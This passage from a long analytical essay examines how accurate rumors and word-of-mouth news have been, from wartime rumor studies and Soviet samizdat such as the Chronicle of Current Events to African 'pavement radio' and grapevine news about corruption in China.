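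That difference may matter more than the psychologists acknowledged. Nicholas DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* describes a laboratory study in which stories passed from person to person stayed more accurate when each teller and listener could discuss them. Allport and Postman's volunteers also heard only one version each and could not check it against the picture on the screen.

Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* gathers further objections. People don't easily forget the details of something that involves them personally, and real rumors can gain details as well as lose them. In Peterson and Gist's 1951 study of the public excitement over the murder of a 15-year-old girl, people who suspected a man she had babysat for added stories about his marriage and his absence from a party at the time of the crime. Shibutani suggests that each item in a rumor may get shorter while people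 keep adding new ones.

The psychologists' conclusion also depends on an unusual definition. They wrote that rumor is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct," but they defined a rumor as a topical claim that circulates without "secure standards of evidence." They said that when a report proved trustworthy, people had usually been able to check it against a source such as a newspaper or the radio, and that it was doubtful whether to call such a report a rumor. On that definition, if a soldier hears that his unit is moving and asks his lieutenant, what he has heard is no longer a rumor once he gets an answer. Checking a claim this way is one of the main things an in-person network lets people do, so a fair test of such networks has to include it.

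### Soldiers who could ask an officer

*Rumors in War* (Caplow, 1947), a field study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, measured the accuracy of rumors. Many became more accurate as they spread, and Shibutani lists several reasons. Men in danger tried to check what they heard, and they dropped details that officials denied. They passed news along a few established paths, to people who had welcomed their earlier reports, and tended to stop dealing with men whose stories had proved wrong.

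These habits reinforced each other. *Rumors during organizational change* (Bordia and DiFonzo, 2013) explains that in a lasting grapevine, a person's standing as a source depends on the accuracy of his reports, so he has a reason not to pass on stories he doubts. Reports also circulated among the same men more than once, giving them several chances to correct errors. Numbers were the main exception. They were often wrong, because even a listener who can recognize a nonsensical story about his own unit has little basis for preferring 300 casualties to 500.

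Caplow's findings are better evidence of how soldiers corrected rumors than of how often they succeeded. Nobody could compare each retelling with an original, as Allport and Postman's audience could, and "many reports" is too vague to give an accuracy rate. Rumors about a unit's next move are also especially easy for soldiers to correct, because somebody nearby has to know about the move in advance, every soldier cares about the answer, and events soon show who was right. The same men would have found it much harder to correct a rumor about another front.

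### A false story that nobody garbled

Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick tested how retelling affects a rumor by planting one at a girls' school. They hinted to several students that someone had stolen examinations. Then the principal interrupted classes and took girls away without explanation. Students who had seen this passed on the rumor at nearly twice the rate of those who hadn't, according to Bordia and DiFonzo. Yet Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, found "absolutely no indication of distortion" in the planted story.

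Part of this is consistent with the picture experiments, although it seems to contradict them directly. Allport and Postman themselves found that people repeat a short statement faithfully, and a rumor about missing exams is much easier to remember than twenty details of a battle.

The girls knew each other, cared about the subject and repeated the story accurately, but the researchers had invented it. The principal could have settled the matter but gave no explanation to anyone. Where the removals were both puzzling and important to the girls, the girls also speculated far more and started new rumors. A network that made no copying errors would pass on a false claim from a fabricated video as accurately as a true one.

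### Rumor on the home front

Most American civilians had nobody to ask about the war. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated. Sixty-eight percent said they were. Three days later, President Roosevelt broadcast a speech denying the rumors, and on February 25 the psychologists asked a similar group the same question. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech thought the losses were greater, compared with roughly 44% of those who had heard or read it.

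The psychologists counted all these doubters as believers in rumor. But according to the New England Historical Society, the administration had kept the extent of the losses from the public, so "greater" may well have been the right answer. Stories that the whole fleet was gone or that Japan held Hawaii were false, but the survey didn't distinguish students who believed them from students who only suspected that the government was withholding something.

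The psychologist Robert Knapp sorted wartime rumors by the emotion they expressed. Of 1,000 rumors collected across the country in 1942, 66% were wedge-driving rumors, which expressed hostility toward some group, such as the claim that Jews were evading the draft. Another 25% were fear rumors, also called bogies, and 2% were wishes, or pipe dreams. The remaining 7% fit none of these types. As victory approached, almost all the rumors were about the end of the fighting.

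These percentages describe the rumors Knapp collected better than the rumors Americans were telling each other. Knapp got many of his from magazine readers, and the magazines had asked for "wild, damaging, morale-eroding stories," according to Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip*. Readers who answered that request had little reason to send in a correct rumor about next month's sugar ration. Knapp's types also don't measure accuracy, since a frightening story can be true.

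Still, some of the stories were badly wrong. After a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, a rumor spread among New Englanders that an American ship with thousands of nurses aboard had been torpedoed. The story about Jews and the draft faded fairly quickly, which Allport and Postman attributed to the plain evidence of heavy Jewish enlistment. But the prejudice behind it remained, and when shortages began, people blamed Jews for the black market.

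Grievances made people more willing to believe such stories. Shibutani describes a 1945 study in which Americans were more likely to accept rumors of waste and special privilege if they thought rationing was unfair or had no close friends or relatives in combat zones. He attributes the second result to less involvement in the war. People with friends or relatives in combat zones may also have been able to ask them about the rumors.

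### The rumor clinics

In March 1942 Knapp and the *Boston Herald* started a rumor clinic to check rumors for civilians, as officers did for Caplow's soldiers. About 300 volunteer "morale wardens," including bartenders, waitresses and factory workers, reported what people around them were saying. Every Sunday the newspaper printed a rumor in italics, followed by the word "FACT" and a refutation. Copies were posted on factory bulletin boards and handed out with pay stubs. At least a dozen clinics were eventually running in cities across the country, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Syracuse.

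The Office of War Information, which Roosevelt created in June 1942 to manage official news, soon came to oppose the rumor clinics. It worked with the Boston clinic for a while, but by October it was sending would-be organizers a long questionnaire and a manual that used the *Herald*'s columns as examples of mistakes. Few groups had the staff to meet its requirements. In 1943 it argued in a *New York Times* feature that refuting rumors helped to spread them, Atlas Obscura reports. The Boston experts disagreed, arguing that a false rumor did more harm if it went unanswered.

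Later research partly supports both sides. According to DiFonzo, people believe a rumor more after hearing it repeatedly and less after hearing a denial, especially if they consider the denial's source honest and well informed. Shibutani considers denials usually ineffective, because a rumor has to be plausible to develop at all. A clinic's effect would therefore have depended on how many readers already knew the rumor. Refuting one that a whole shipyard was repeating probably helped, but printing one that a single bartender had overheard could easily have introduced it to thousands of people.

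The quality of the "FACT" also varied. When the *Herald* took up a rumor that soldiers were paying exorbitant prices in Army canteens, its refutation came from Army Public Relations, which was not a neutral source. A soldier home on leave could have told his family from experience what he paid for cigarettes there.

### The church towers of Belgium

Soldiers who trusted each other could also spread false rumors, with disastrous results. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its soldiers told each other that Catholic priests were inciting the population to murder, that machine guns stood in church towers, and that Belgians were mutilating wounded Germans. German troops killed thousands of civilians in the first weeks of the war, often as punishment for supposed attacks by snipers.

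Shibutani takes the explanation from a 1916 book by Fernand van Langenhove. The invaders had expected no resistance, and the Belgian Army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They interpreted the attacks based on what they had heard about the francs-tireurs, irregular French riflemen who had fought the Germans in 1870. Once a soldier expected civilians to shoot at him, a shot from an unseen Belgian soldier seemed to prove that they were doing so.

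Like Caplow's men, these soldiers lived together, depended on each other and had officers to ask. But an officer in the Pacific could know where his unit was going next, while an officer in a Belgian village often hadn't seen who fired the shot either. The villagers knew more, but the soldiers suspected them. Soldiers who compared stories would have found that they agreed, but this was poor evidence because the same memory of 1870 had shaped all the stories.

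### Calm, excitement and repeated contact

Shibutani compared many case studies and concluded that a rumor's accuracy depends on how excited people are. If excitement is mild, people talk through their established networks, judge reports critically and usually settle on a version that is plausible and reasonably accurate. If it is intense, they relax their standards, accept whatever fits the mood and start listening to strangers. In 1955, a week after disastrous floods, a false alarm that a dam was about to break sent the people of Port Jervis, New York, streaming out of town. Most people turned first to friends and relatives, but some warned anyone within earshot. When people are bored, they pass on rumors for entertainment without believing them.

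The sociologist H. Taylor Buckner added the effect of repeated contact in *A Theory of Rumor Transmission* (1965). In a close-knit group, hearing a claim from several people and discussing it makes the group's version more accurate if members are able and inclined to judge the claim critically, and less accurate if they aren't. Similarly, in the odds calculation for a chain of hearers, six who each favor true claims two to one multiply the odds that a claim is true by 64, while six who favor false claims two to one divide those odds by 64.

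This explains why both the Pacific and the Belgian cases are possible, though it is easier to apply afterward than in advance. Caplow's soldiers were at war and had plenty to be excited about, yet danger made them check more carefully. Calling a group excited because it believed something false would be circular. Calm alone doesn't make a group accurate either. DiFonzo describes a study of prison inmates, who discussed who was informing on them until they reached a consensus and then demanded that everyone accept it. Inmates have plenty of time and see the same people every day, but they have no safe way to ask the guards, and someone who disputes the verdict may become the next suspect.

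*How idle is idle talk* (2007), a review of a century of research, rejects gullibility and a lack of critical capacity as the main explanations. It argues that people often knowingly create the ambiguity around a rumor, so their goals in the conversation matter as much as how clever they are. Bordia and DiFonzo found that people who want the facts tend to say "I am not sure about this, but I have heard," and to ask whether anyone else has heard it. People who mainly want to please a listener, or to take revenge on a boss, may present the same claim as fact.

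Those small warnings are useful but easily lost. In 1942, *LIFE* magazine had a man tell a stranger that Boston's chimneys could hide anti-aircraft guns. According to Atlas Obscura, Bostonians were soon hearing that their rooftops were full of them.

### The 95% figure from workplaces

The highest accuracy figure comes from peacetime offices. For their book *Rumor Psychology*, DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals about rumors they had encountered at work. They found that workplace rumors are mostly about 95% accurate, according to Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*.

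A high figure is plausible for small, stable workplaces, but the participants chose the rumors from memory and judged the truth of each one themselves. Predictions that came true are easier to remember than those that didn't, so the figure is probably too high. If 80% of workplace rumors were true and people were about five times as likely to recall a true one as a false one, they would report 95%. If only half were true, people would have to be 19 times as likely to recall the true ones to report 95%, which would be an extreme bias.

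An earlier survey, *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2002), has a similar problem. It asked senior communications executives at Fortune 500 companies and the heads of public relations firms about rumors they had experienced. More active rumors tended to be more accurate. Discussion may have made these rumors more accurate, as it did among Caplow's soldiers, or people may have talked more about rumors that were turning out to be true. Executives also hear mainly about rumors that cause enough trouble to reach them.

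A better method would be to collect rumors before anyone knows how they will turn out. Bordia and colleagues came close at a large Australian hospital that was reorganizing and moving to a new building. They surveyed all 3,200 employees and asked for the last rumor each had heard about the changes, which left less room to pick a memorable one. The 776 people who answered that question mostly reported rumors about how the changes would affect their jobs or what the changes involved. The researchers classified the rumors by subject but didn't score them for accuracy. Checking a year later which ones had come true would have given a much more reliable figure than 95%.

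### Somebody who knows

A stake in the truth, time to ask questions, and the prospect of meeting the same people again helped soldiers and office workers keep rumors accurate, but only if they could reach someone who knew the facts. DiFonzo contrasts established workplace grapevines, which tend to be accurate, with rumors after natural disasters, which tend to be false. Earthquake survivors have a strong reason to want the truth, but for the first few hours they may be unable to reach anyone who knows it.

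Relying on an informed person also leaves people open to being misled by him. Caplow's soldiers dropped the details that officials denied, which improved their rumors as long as the officials were honest and well informed. Doing the same would have made Americans less accurate about Pearl Harbor in the winter of 1942, when the government was concealing its losses. Soldiers with only one officer to ask are as vulnerable as a town with only one train driver, and they won't notice that he is misleading them unless some of them know another officer or saw the events themselves.

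## How did people check news under Soviet censorship?

Soviet citizens had much less reason to trust an official answer than Caplow's soldiers, who could make a rumor more accurate by asking an officer if the officer was honest. The Communist Party controlled every legal newspaper and broadcaster, and telling a politically unacceptable joke could lead to a long sentence in a labor camp. People still checked news, mostly by asking friends and comparing their answers with the newspapers and, during the Cold War, with foreign radio. In 1968, dissidents in Moscow began to do this systematically for an underground periodical. The state later investigated enough of the periodical's reports that we can roughly estimate how many were wrong.

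### What refugees remembered

The writer Isaac Babel is said to have remarked during Stalin's Great Terror that a man talked freely only with his wife, at night and under the blankets. The historian Sarah Davies, in *Stalin, Propaganda and Soviet Society during the Great Terror*, describes a lively and efficient network of unofficial news that still survived in the most repressive years.

Raymond Bauer and David Gleicher examined how much people relied on this kind of talk in their 1953 article *Word-of-Mouth Communication in the Soviet Union* (reprinted in Dexter and White's 1964 *People, Society, and Mass Communications*). They used about 2,700 questionnaires and more than 300 interviews that a Harvard project had gathered from Soviet refugees in 1950 and 1951. Half of those interviewed named word of mouth as a regular source of news, and a third of those who ranked their sources put it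 first, even though the refugees repeatedly said that nobody dared talk to anybody.

| Source | Regular source | Most important source |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 89% | 43% |
| Word of mouth | 50% | 33% |
| Radio | 50% | 12% |
| Meetings | 19% | 2% |
| Personal observation | 14% | 5% |

Refugees are a poor sample of the people they left behind. All but about eighty of these refugees had left before the end of the war, so many were recalling the 1930s, and most had reasons to dislike the regime. Bauer and Gleicher tested whether that dislike had led people to exaggerate their use of unofficial news, in which case the most hostile refugees should have reported hearing rumors most often. Of the most hostile, 12% said they had heard rumors frequently, compared with 27% of the least hostile. The pattern was clear among professionals and office employees but slightly reversed among peasants.

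This test can't show how refugees differed from people who stayed, so Bauer and Gleicher warned against applying their percentages to the whole Soviet population. They relied more on comparisons between groups within the sample.

### A newspaper for farmers, a corrective for engineers

The biggest difference was between peasants and professionals. Professionals were about four times as likely to say they heard rumors frequently. The article's text gives 52% for professionals and 13% for peasants, while its table works out at roughly 38% and 9%, but the ratio is similar. Peasants heard less news of any kind and relied more on word of mouth for it. Among respondents who named a most important source, 73% of peasants and 32% of professionals chose word of mouth. Only 19 peasants answered that question, so their exact figure means little, but Bauer and Gleicher had plenty of other evidence that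 peasants relied more on word of mouth.

Farmhands got their news from talk instead of newspapers. One learned about the 1939 pact between Stalin and Hitler while chatting with his brigade leader. Truck drivers, seasonal workers, labor recruiters from the cities and farmers returning from city markets also brought news that no newspaper would print, such as how badly people were living elsewhere. Many of them had seen these conditions themselves, so villagers could question witnesses about them directly.

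Many retellings separated the same village from anyone with direct knowledge of foreign affairs. A rumor that the United States had attacked the Soviet Union spread through one Ukrainian collective farm several times. Timothy Johnston's book *Being Soviet*, in a passage quoted on a Dickinson College student blog, describes a natural selection of credible rumors much like David Coady's filter. But people who had no means of checking found an American attack credible, and the earlier false alarms evidently didn't stop them from repeating the next one.

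Professionals read the newspapers closely and corrected them with what they heard in conversation. One refugee explained, "Rumors made it possible to read the newspaper intelligently." Refugees called this unofficial news OBS, from the initials of a Russian phrase meaning "one old woman said." Some professionals worked at news desks, saw foreign publications or prepared the production figures that the press misreported, and the rest often knew someone who did. They also had a practical reason to ask around, since an unexpected policy change could keep them from finishing the work they were responsible for.

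About 95% of the professionals who compared rumor with the official media said rumor was more reliable, as did 56% of the peasants. Bauer and Gleicher concluded that professionals heard better rumors. They had good reason to reject political feeling as the explanation for the gap, because the more and less hostile members of each class gave nearly the same answers. But nobody checked the rumors against events, and rumors could be more reliable than a censored newspaper and still often be wrong. Peasants may also have been less sure how to answer, since only 104 of them compared rumor with the official media, while 261 rated the press.

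### Comparing friends, newspapers and foreign radio

Later surveys suggest that talk remained important after Stalin's death. In the late 1970s, researchers for Radio Liberty, a US-funded station in Munich that broadcast to the Soviet Union, drew on 4,496 interviews with Soviet city dwellers traveling abroad. Their director, R. Eugene Parta, reports in *Western Radio's Place in the USSR Media Environment* that 49% used word of mouth for local news, level with newspapers and ahead of domestic radio (44%), official meetings (43%) and television (38%). Television led for national and international news, at about 55% for each, but it was highly centralized and covered local events poorly.

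These travelers were an unusual group too, since the Soviet state decided who could go abroad. Soviet sociologists had other biases, including a reluctance to ask awkward questions. *Soviet Public Opinion and the Effectiveness of Party Ideological Work* (Remington, 1983) found that none of their many surveys on news sources offered Western radio as an answer. Yet they too found that 50% of people in Leningrad cited conversation as a source of local news. The refugees, travelers and Leningraders answered somewhat different questions, so the near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. But these groups had different reasons to shade their answers, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the result.

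Some people needed friends to explain the news as well as to check it. Remington describes a Soviet study of 300 people in which only 12% could fully understand ordinary newspaper articles. He finds the figure hard to believe, but thinks a third or more of the population may have needed help with the official language.

Most people who wanted information combined several sources, according to Parta. This could work well because the sources had different faults. Soviet editors and American-funded broadcasters had opposite reasons to slant the news, so an event that both reported had very probably happened, even if they disagreed about its meaning. A friend who had been there could add what both left out. If the newspapers didn't report an embarrassing story, that was almost no evidence against it, because the censors would have suppressed it if it were true. A reader could reasonably assume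 he would have heard about such an event only if he had friends in a position to know.

Friends and foreign radio were less independent than they seemed. In *Under the Radar* (2022), Parta estimates that about a third of urban adults listened to Western radio and that many others heard its news secondhand. Parta also found that listeners tended to rely on word of mouth as well, and he concludes that conversation amplified the broadcasts. Someone who heard a story from two colleagues and then from the BBC might have had three sources or only one, and asking the colleagues how they knew could be awkward. Party members listened to Western radio about as often as everyone else but were much less likely to discuss it.

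Another survey shows how hard it is to judge afterward whether friends' reports were accurate. Sociologists asked workers on the Baikal-Amur Railroad, a huge construction project in Siberia, how they had learned what life there was like. Just over 51% cited relatives, friends and acquaintances, while 43% cited recruiters, youth-league officials or the mass media. Close to half said their opinion of conditions had worsened once they arrived. The sociologists blamed unscrupulous recruiters, and enough workers had relied on official sources for those sources to account for nearly all of the disappointment. But Remington doesn't report which sources the disappointed workers had used, so friends may also have made conditions sound better than they were.

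By 1988, censorship had loosened under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness. Travelers reported using Soviet newspapers more and word of mouth less than before. Many people had evidently depended on their friends for news because the newspapers were so bad.

### A newspaper without an address

Samizdat, uncensored texts that people typed and passed from hand to hand, consisted mostly of poetry and other banned literature until the mid-1960s. Then several writers went on trial, and people in the courtroom secretly took notes and circulated them. According to *Underground News in the USSR* (Brown, 2017), this led in April 1968 to *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a typewritten periodical about arrests, political trials and conditions in labor camps. Its first editor was Natalya Gorbanevskaya, a poet, translator and very good typist. That December, the editors wrote in *Samizdat,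 Dec '68* (1968) that samizdat had begun to serve as a newspaper and that its readers were also its volunteer publishers.

The Chronicle's editors could not print their names or an address, so in *Human Rights Year continues, Dec 1968* (1968) they told readers with information to give it to the person who had supplied their copy. That person would tell his own supplier, and so on until the news reached the editors. They warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, "or else you will be taken for a police informer."

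Suppose a nurse in Kirov hears a released prisoner describe a beating. She tells the colleague who lends her the Chronicle, the colleague tells a cousin in Moscow, and the cousin tells a friend of an editor, who passes it on. At each step, the listener knows the speaker, can ask questions and can drop a story that sounds wrong. But the editor never meets the prisoner or the nurse, and has to trust that the friend was right to trust the cousin. If the editor wants to know which guard did it, the question has to go back through the same people. Secrecy protected everyone involved by hiding much of what an ordinary newspaper would want to check about where a story came from.

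Written evidence partly made up for this, because a prisoner's letter can pass through five people and still keep details that a retold account would lose. When the KGB, the Soviet security police, searched the apartment of a later editor, Sergei Kovalyov, it found letters from labor camps, lists of convicted people and notes on arrests and trials, some with his comments in the margins. Prosecutors compared these papers with published issues to show that he had worked on those issues.

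Reports of trials often depended on the memory of a few relatives. When a Moscow court tried the physicist Yury Orlov in May 1978, officials admitted his wife and two sons but no other family or friends. They confiscated the family's tape recorders and forbade them to take notes. The Chronicle still carried a long account that put the judge's interruptions in quotation marks. Amnesty International translated it in *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1979). Orlov's family had advantages over Allport and Postman's volunteers, since the family had heard the trial themselves, cared intensely about the outcome and could compare their recollections each evening. Even so, their account of the charges is probably more reliable than their quotations of the judge.

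Several of the people behind the Chronicle were scientists, and they wanted its reports to be accurate and unemotional, even when the subject was tragic. In *Chronicle's reliability & accuracy, '69* (1969), they promised to say when an item rested on rumor and asked readers to be careful about what they sent in. A written label was more likely to survive than a spoken warning, because a typist copying the page would copy the label along with the claim.

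### Six copies at a time

According to *The "Chronicle" in Russian* on the Chronicle's website, the editors and their assistants typed each issue with carbon paper, producing a top copy and five carbons. Each of the six copies went to someone they trusted, who typed six more. If every recipient had done the same, the first retyping would have produced 36 new copies and the second 216. The website puts a question mark after this calculation because nobody knows how many recipients typed copies.

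Retyping preserved long passages far better than word of mouth did, but it was less reliable for isolated facts. The editors acknowledged in 1969 that errors in names, dates and numbers increased as people repeatedly retyped an issue. Readers can correct most misprints from context, but they may not notice if a typist changes a five-year sentence to a six-year one, because the text still makes sense.

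Suppose each typist got one name in 200 wrong. About 1.5% of the names would be wrong after three retypings and 3% after six. In the yes-or-no chain, a second mistake would correct the first, but a typist who miscopies a garbled surname is very unlikely to produce the right one.

Carbon paper also made some errors hard to detect. A typing mistake on the top sheet went through to all five carbons, so six friends who compared copies from one typing would have found no differences. Comparing copies from different typists was a much better check. An item in *The "Chronicle" about itself* shows the kind of error this could reveal. In August 1970, the editors noted that some copies of a trial report had called the defense lawyer the prosecutor.

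According to a translator's note to the 1969 statement, when two copies of the same issue reached the West, they differed only in spelling. The main reason for caution, also given in the note, is that copies that reached the West may have come from people close to the editors, before many typists had handled the text. A student in a provincial city who received a fifth-generation carbon copy may have read a less accurate version, but nobody collected enough of those copies to find out.

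### Corrections and delays

The Chronicle's editors regularly printed corrections, many of them very minor. *Corrections to previous issues* includes one from December 1968 that named a different linguist as an expert in a famous case against two writers. In February 1969, the editors corrected an officer's location from the labor camps of Mordovia to those of Komi. In March 1976, they corrected the reported length of a man's sentence from three years to two and a half, ten weeks after the date of the issue containing the error.

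Other corrections took much longer. In August 1968 the Chronicle reported that Czech newspapers had disappeared from Moscow's bookstalls even before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. *Corrections to several issues, March 1971* (1971) withdrew this claim two and a half years later. The newspapers had been on sale right up to the invasion, but seemed to vanish because more people were buying them. Any number of people who passed an empty rack could honestly have agreed that the papers were gone, and their reports would still have wrongly suggested that the government had removed them.

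The same set of corrections fixed the date of a decree about the Meskhetians, a deported people who wanted to return to their homeland. The Chronicle had dated it October 31, 1956. There were two decrees, from April 28, 1956 and October 31, 1957, and someone had combined the year of the first with the day and month of the second. Few readers could have noticed the mistake, because the state had never published either decree.

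Printed corrections show that the editors were willing to admit mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many there were. The editors learned of an error only if someone who knew the facts read the issue and got word back to them. Corrections also spread slowly because they had to be typed out like the rest of each issue. When the March 1971 issue appeared, uncorrected copies of the August 1968 issue were still circulating, and some people who had read the older issue presumably never saw the newer one.

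The Chronicle was slow even when all went well. It began as a bimonthly, so a report could wait two months before anyone started retyping it. At worst it stopped altogether, as when the KGB threatened to arrest any new editor in an investigation called Case 24. The issue for the end of 1972 and the two for 1973 did not appear until May 1974. The chain had never hidden the editors very well from the police. A KGB memorandum in the Bukovsky Archive's *"A Chronicle of Current Events" (11 June 1968)* (2016) named Gorbanevskaya and two others within six weeks of the first issue, although Vera Chalidze, who retyped copies and knew Gorbanevskaya personally, did not know that Gorbanevskaya was the editor.

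### The 172 reports that investigators checked

In December 1975, a court in Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, tried Kovalyov for anti-Soviet agitation. The charges covered seven issues of the Chronicle, and the prosecution wanted to show that their contents were slanderous. Investigators therefore checked a large number of the Chronicle's reports for accuracy, which hardly ever happens to an underground network.

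Kovalyov's friend Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, gave the results at a press conference six days after the verdict. According to *The Trial of Sergei Kovalyov, December 1975* (1975), published in the Chronicle's 38th issue, the seven issues contained 694 items, of which investigators had checked 172. They accepted 89 as accurate. Kovalyov conceded that 11 might contain mistakes but denied that any were deliberate. He had prepared to defend the remaining 72.

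If Kovalyov was right about all 72 contested items, at most 11 of the 172 were wrong, or about 6%. The share could be lower, since he said only that he could not exclude a mistake in those 11. If the investigators were right about every item they didn't accept, the 72 contested items were wrong too, for a total of 83, or 48%.

The 89 is the most valuable figure because it counts the reports accepted by investigators who were trying to convict Kovalyov. They had strong reason to reject any report they could, and they had access to the prisons, hospitals and police files involved. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than a supporter's praise. If Sakharov reported the count correctly, at least about half of the items they examined were accurate.

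The trial suggests, though only indirectly, that the true error rate was closer to 6% than to 48%. The prosecution examined only seven items and presumably chose those that best supported its case. Sakharov said it cast doubt on only one or two minor ones. In its own report of the trial, the Chronicle acknowledged that two witnesses, a bulldozer operator and a woman from Arkhangelsk, partly refuted what it had printed.

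Other prosecution witnesses were employees answering accusations against their own institutions. A prisoner named Yakov Khantsis had stated that guards beat him and put him in a punishment cell seven times. A prison warder replied that nobody could physically endure the cell seven times. When Kovalyov asked whether Khantsis had ever been violent, the warder said he didn't remember. The judge disallowed many of Kovalyov's questions and refused to call most of his witnesses. On the third day, after guards had kept several witnesses out of the courtroom, Kovalyov demanded that the court admit them and his friends. The judge refused and had him removed. The court sentenced him in his absence to seven years in a labor camp and three in exile, without ever testing his answers on the 72.

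Investigators did not choose the 172 items at random. If they chose reports they expected to disprove, the other 522 were probably more accurate. If all 522 were correct, the error rate for the seven issues would be between 1.6% and 12%. But investigators may also have skipped reports that were impossible to check, such as what a guard said to a prisoner when they were alone. Errors in such reports would also be the hardest for the editors to catch.

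The 6% error rate is also per item rather than per fact, and an item could be a report of a single arrest or a long account of a trial with dozens of names and dates. Investigators might have accepted one item as accurate despite a misspelled surname, or counted another as false because of one wrong detail. The error rate per fact could therefore be lower or higher than 6%.

Sakharov was not a neutral source. He had helped write some of the appeals for which the court was trying Kovalyov, he had waited outside because officials wouldn't let him into the courtroom, and his figures appeared in the periodical whose accuracy was at issue. The figures are somewhat more credible because the three categories add up to exactly 172 and because he volunteered the 11 possible mistakes, which a propagandist could have left out.

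As NZPA-Reuter reported it in *Sergei Kovalev Russia denies trial report* (1976), the official response did not challenge his arithmetic or give another count. Alexander Sukharev, the first deputy minister of justice, said that the court had examined the case objectively and that lists of Soviet political prisoners circulating in the West contained "fantastic lies." He also said that a shortage of seats had limited attendance, so both sides agreed that people who wanted to get in had been left outside. Professional journalists also made copying errors. The Reuter report gave Kovalyov's sentence as ten years in a labor camp followed by exile, apparently because someone had added the three years of exile to the seven in the camp and then mentioned exile again.

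### Printed in New York, broadcast from Munich

Hand-typed copies of the Chronicle could not have reached a large population. If a typist made six copies, and each copy was retyped into six more for two further rounds, there would be 258 copies. Even if twenty people read each one, that is about 5,000 readers in a country of roughly 250 million. Most people who knew what the Chronicle reported probably learned it from foreign radio, or from someone who had been listening.

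Couriers, probably including diplomats and travelers from Eastern Europe, smuggled issues of the Chronicle out of the country. Martin Dewhirst, a British lecturer who helped prepare samizdat for Radio Liberty, told Brown that a new issue went to the top of the pile because it had so few factual mistakes. Khronika Press published the Russian text in New York, and Amnesty International issued English translations from 1971. *Samizdat 1968* (Corti, 2018) notes that Russian émigré journals in France, Germany and the United States also took an interest in samizdat, but that few Western scholars yet considered it a serious source on the Soviet Union. Peter Reddaway, a young lecturer in London, did, and he translated and annotated the first eleven issues.

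Foreign publication greatly reduced the copying problem. Every copy of a printed issue was identical, and an announcer in Munich could read one version to listeners across the Soviet Union at once. A shortwave listener in Siberia might have received a more accurate text than a Muscovite with a faint carbon copy from the fifth retyping. The broadcasters needed the Chronicle just as much, because they had little access to events inside the country and the Chronicle's editors had sources from the big cities to the provinces.

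The outside organizations did little to verify the reports, however, since they could not visit a prison in Kirov. Amnesty International considered the Chronicle authentic and reliable but said it could not guarantee everything in it. Amnesty's decision to translate the Chronicle was some evidence of its quality but did not independently confirm the reports. A nurse in Kirov who passed on a prisoner's story and heard it months later on Radio Liberty could easily have taken the broadcast as confirmation, although the station in Munich was only repeating her own report.

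## How well does word of mouth work where official media are distrusted?

A riot in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, reportedly left more than 50 people dead in December 1984. Thousands of residents saw the killings, and the government dismissed several army and police chiefs afterward. The government-owned media never mentioned the riot and a Catholic newspaper was slow to report it, but residents talked about it for weeks. Ellis (1989), in *Tuning In to Pavement Radio*, uses the riot to illustrate what French-speaking Africans call *radio trottoir*, or pavement radio. This is unofficial talk about current affairs, mostly in towns, at places such as bars, markets and taxi parks.

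According to Ellis, listeners most readily believe people whose jobs bring them close to the powerful, such as government drivers, servants and hairdressers, and people who travel, such as market sellers and long-distance truck drivers. This rule is sensible but limited, because a minister's driver may know that his boss went to the bank but is much less likely to know why.

Pavement radio also worked well in Cameroon, where it carried news of a 1979 coup attempt that no newspaper or broadcast appears to have mentioned. Ellis thinks the reports were almost certainly at least partly accurate. After another attempt in April 1984, official accounts gave so little detail that rumors about its causes and casualties multiplied. President Paul Biya eventually told Cameroonians on national radio, "Truth comes from above; rumour comes from below."

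Some of what spread by word of mouth was wrong. In late 1981, many people in Antananarivo believed someone was castrating corpses for ritual purposes and blamed North Korean aid workers, who were unpopular. When President Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea died in 1984, townspeople in the capital refused to believe it and said he was living elsewhere.

Ellis chose these examples to show that pavement radio deserved study, so they don't show how often it was accurate. The stories of the riot and the castrations are still useful to compare, because the same city passed on both within about three years, presumably through many of the same people. Thousands of them had seen the riot, but Ellis mentions nobody who had seen one of the corpses.

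Ellis attributes pavement radio partly to Africa's oral traditions and partly to poor official news. Willems, in *Reconceptualising Radio Trottoir as a Media-related Practice*, considers such explanations incomplete and argues for studying pavement radio as part of the wider relationship between the state and its citizens. Soviet engineers read the newspapers closely and still relied on the same kind of talk, so it does not require an oral culture.

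Africans now have many more sources to compare with what they hear. In 1977, by Ellis's figures, sub-Saharan Africa had 62 radios for every 1,000 people. In 2024 and 2025, the survey network Afrobarometer asked people in 38 countries where they got news at least a few times a week. Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing* reports that 59% got it from radio, 53% from television, 50% from social media, 38% from other internet sources and 13% from newspapers. The survey included 45,600 interviews, according to Afrobarometer's *World Press Freedom Day* (2026).

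Many of those people doubt what the media tell them. Across the 38 countries, 43% said their country's media faced censorship or government interference. The share who called the media largely free ranged from 81% in Tanzania to 16% in Congo-Brazzaville. Afrobarometer doesn't report conversation as a news source, so we can't tell from its figures whether people rely on pavement radio less than they did in the 1980s. Pavement radio still reaches people whom the internet doesn't. Only 36% of the population of the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region was online in 2025, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

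### Hearing about corruption in China

In a 2002 survey of 3,183 people in mainland China, about 20% said that they or their families had personally experienced government corruption in recent years, but 38% said it was fairly common or almost universal in their local government. In *When Grapevine News Meets Mass Media*, Zhu, Lu and Shi (2013) tried to explain how people without such experience formed their opinions.

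When interviewers asked those people directly, 57% named the mass media as their main source on the subject and 20% named colleagues or other people. Zhu and colleagues then tested how each source affected opinion. They classified people as having access to grapevine news if they had heard or discussed any in the past month. They also counted the local corruption cases that newspapers in each province had reported that year.

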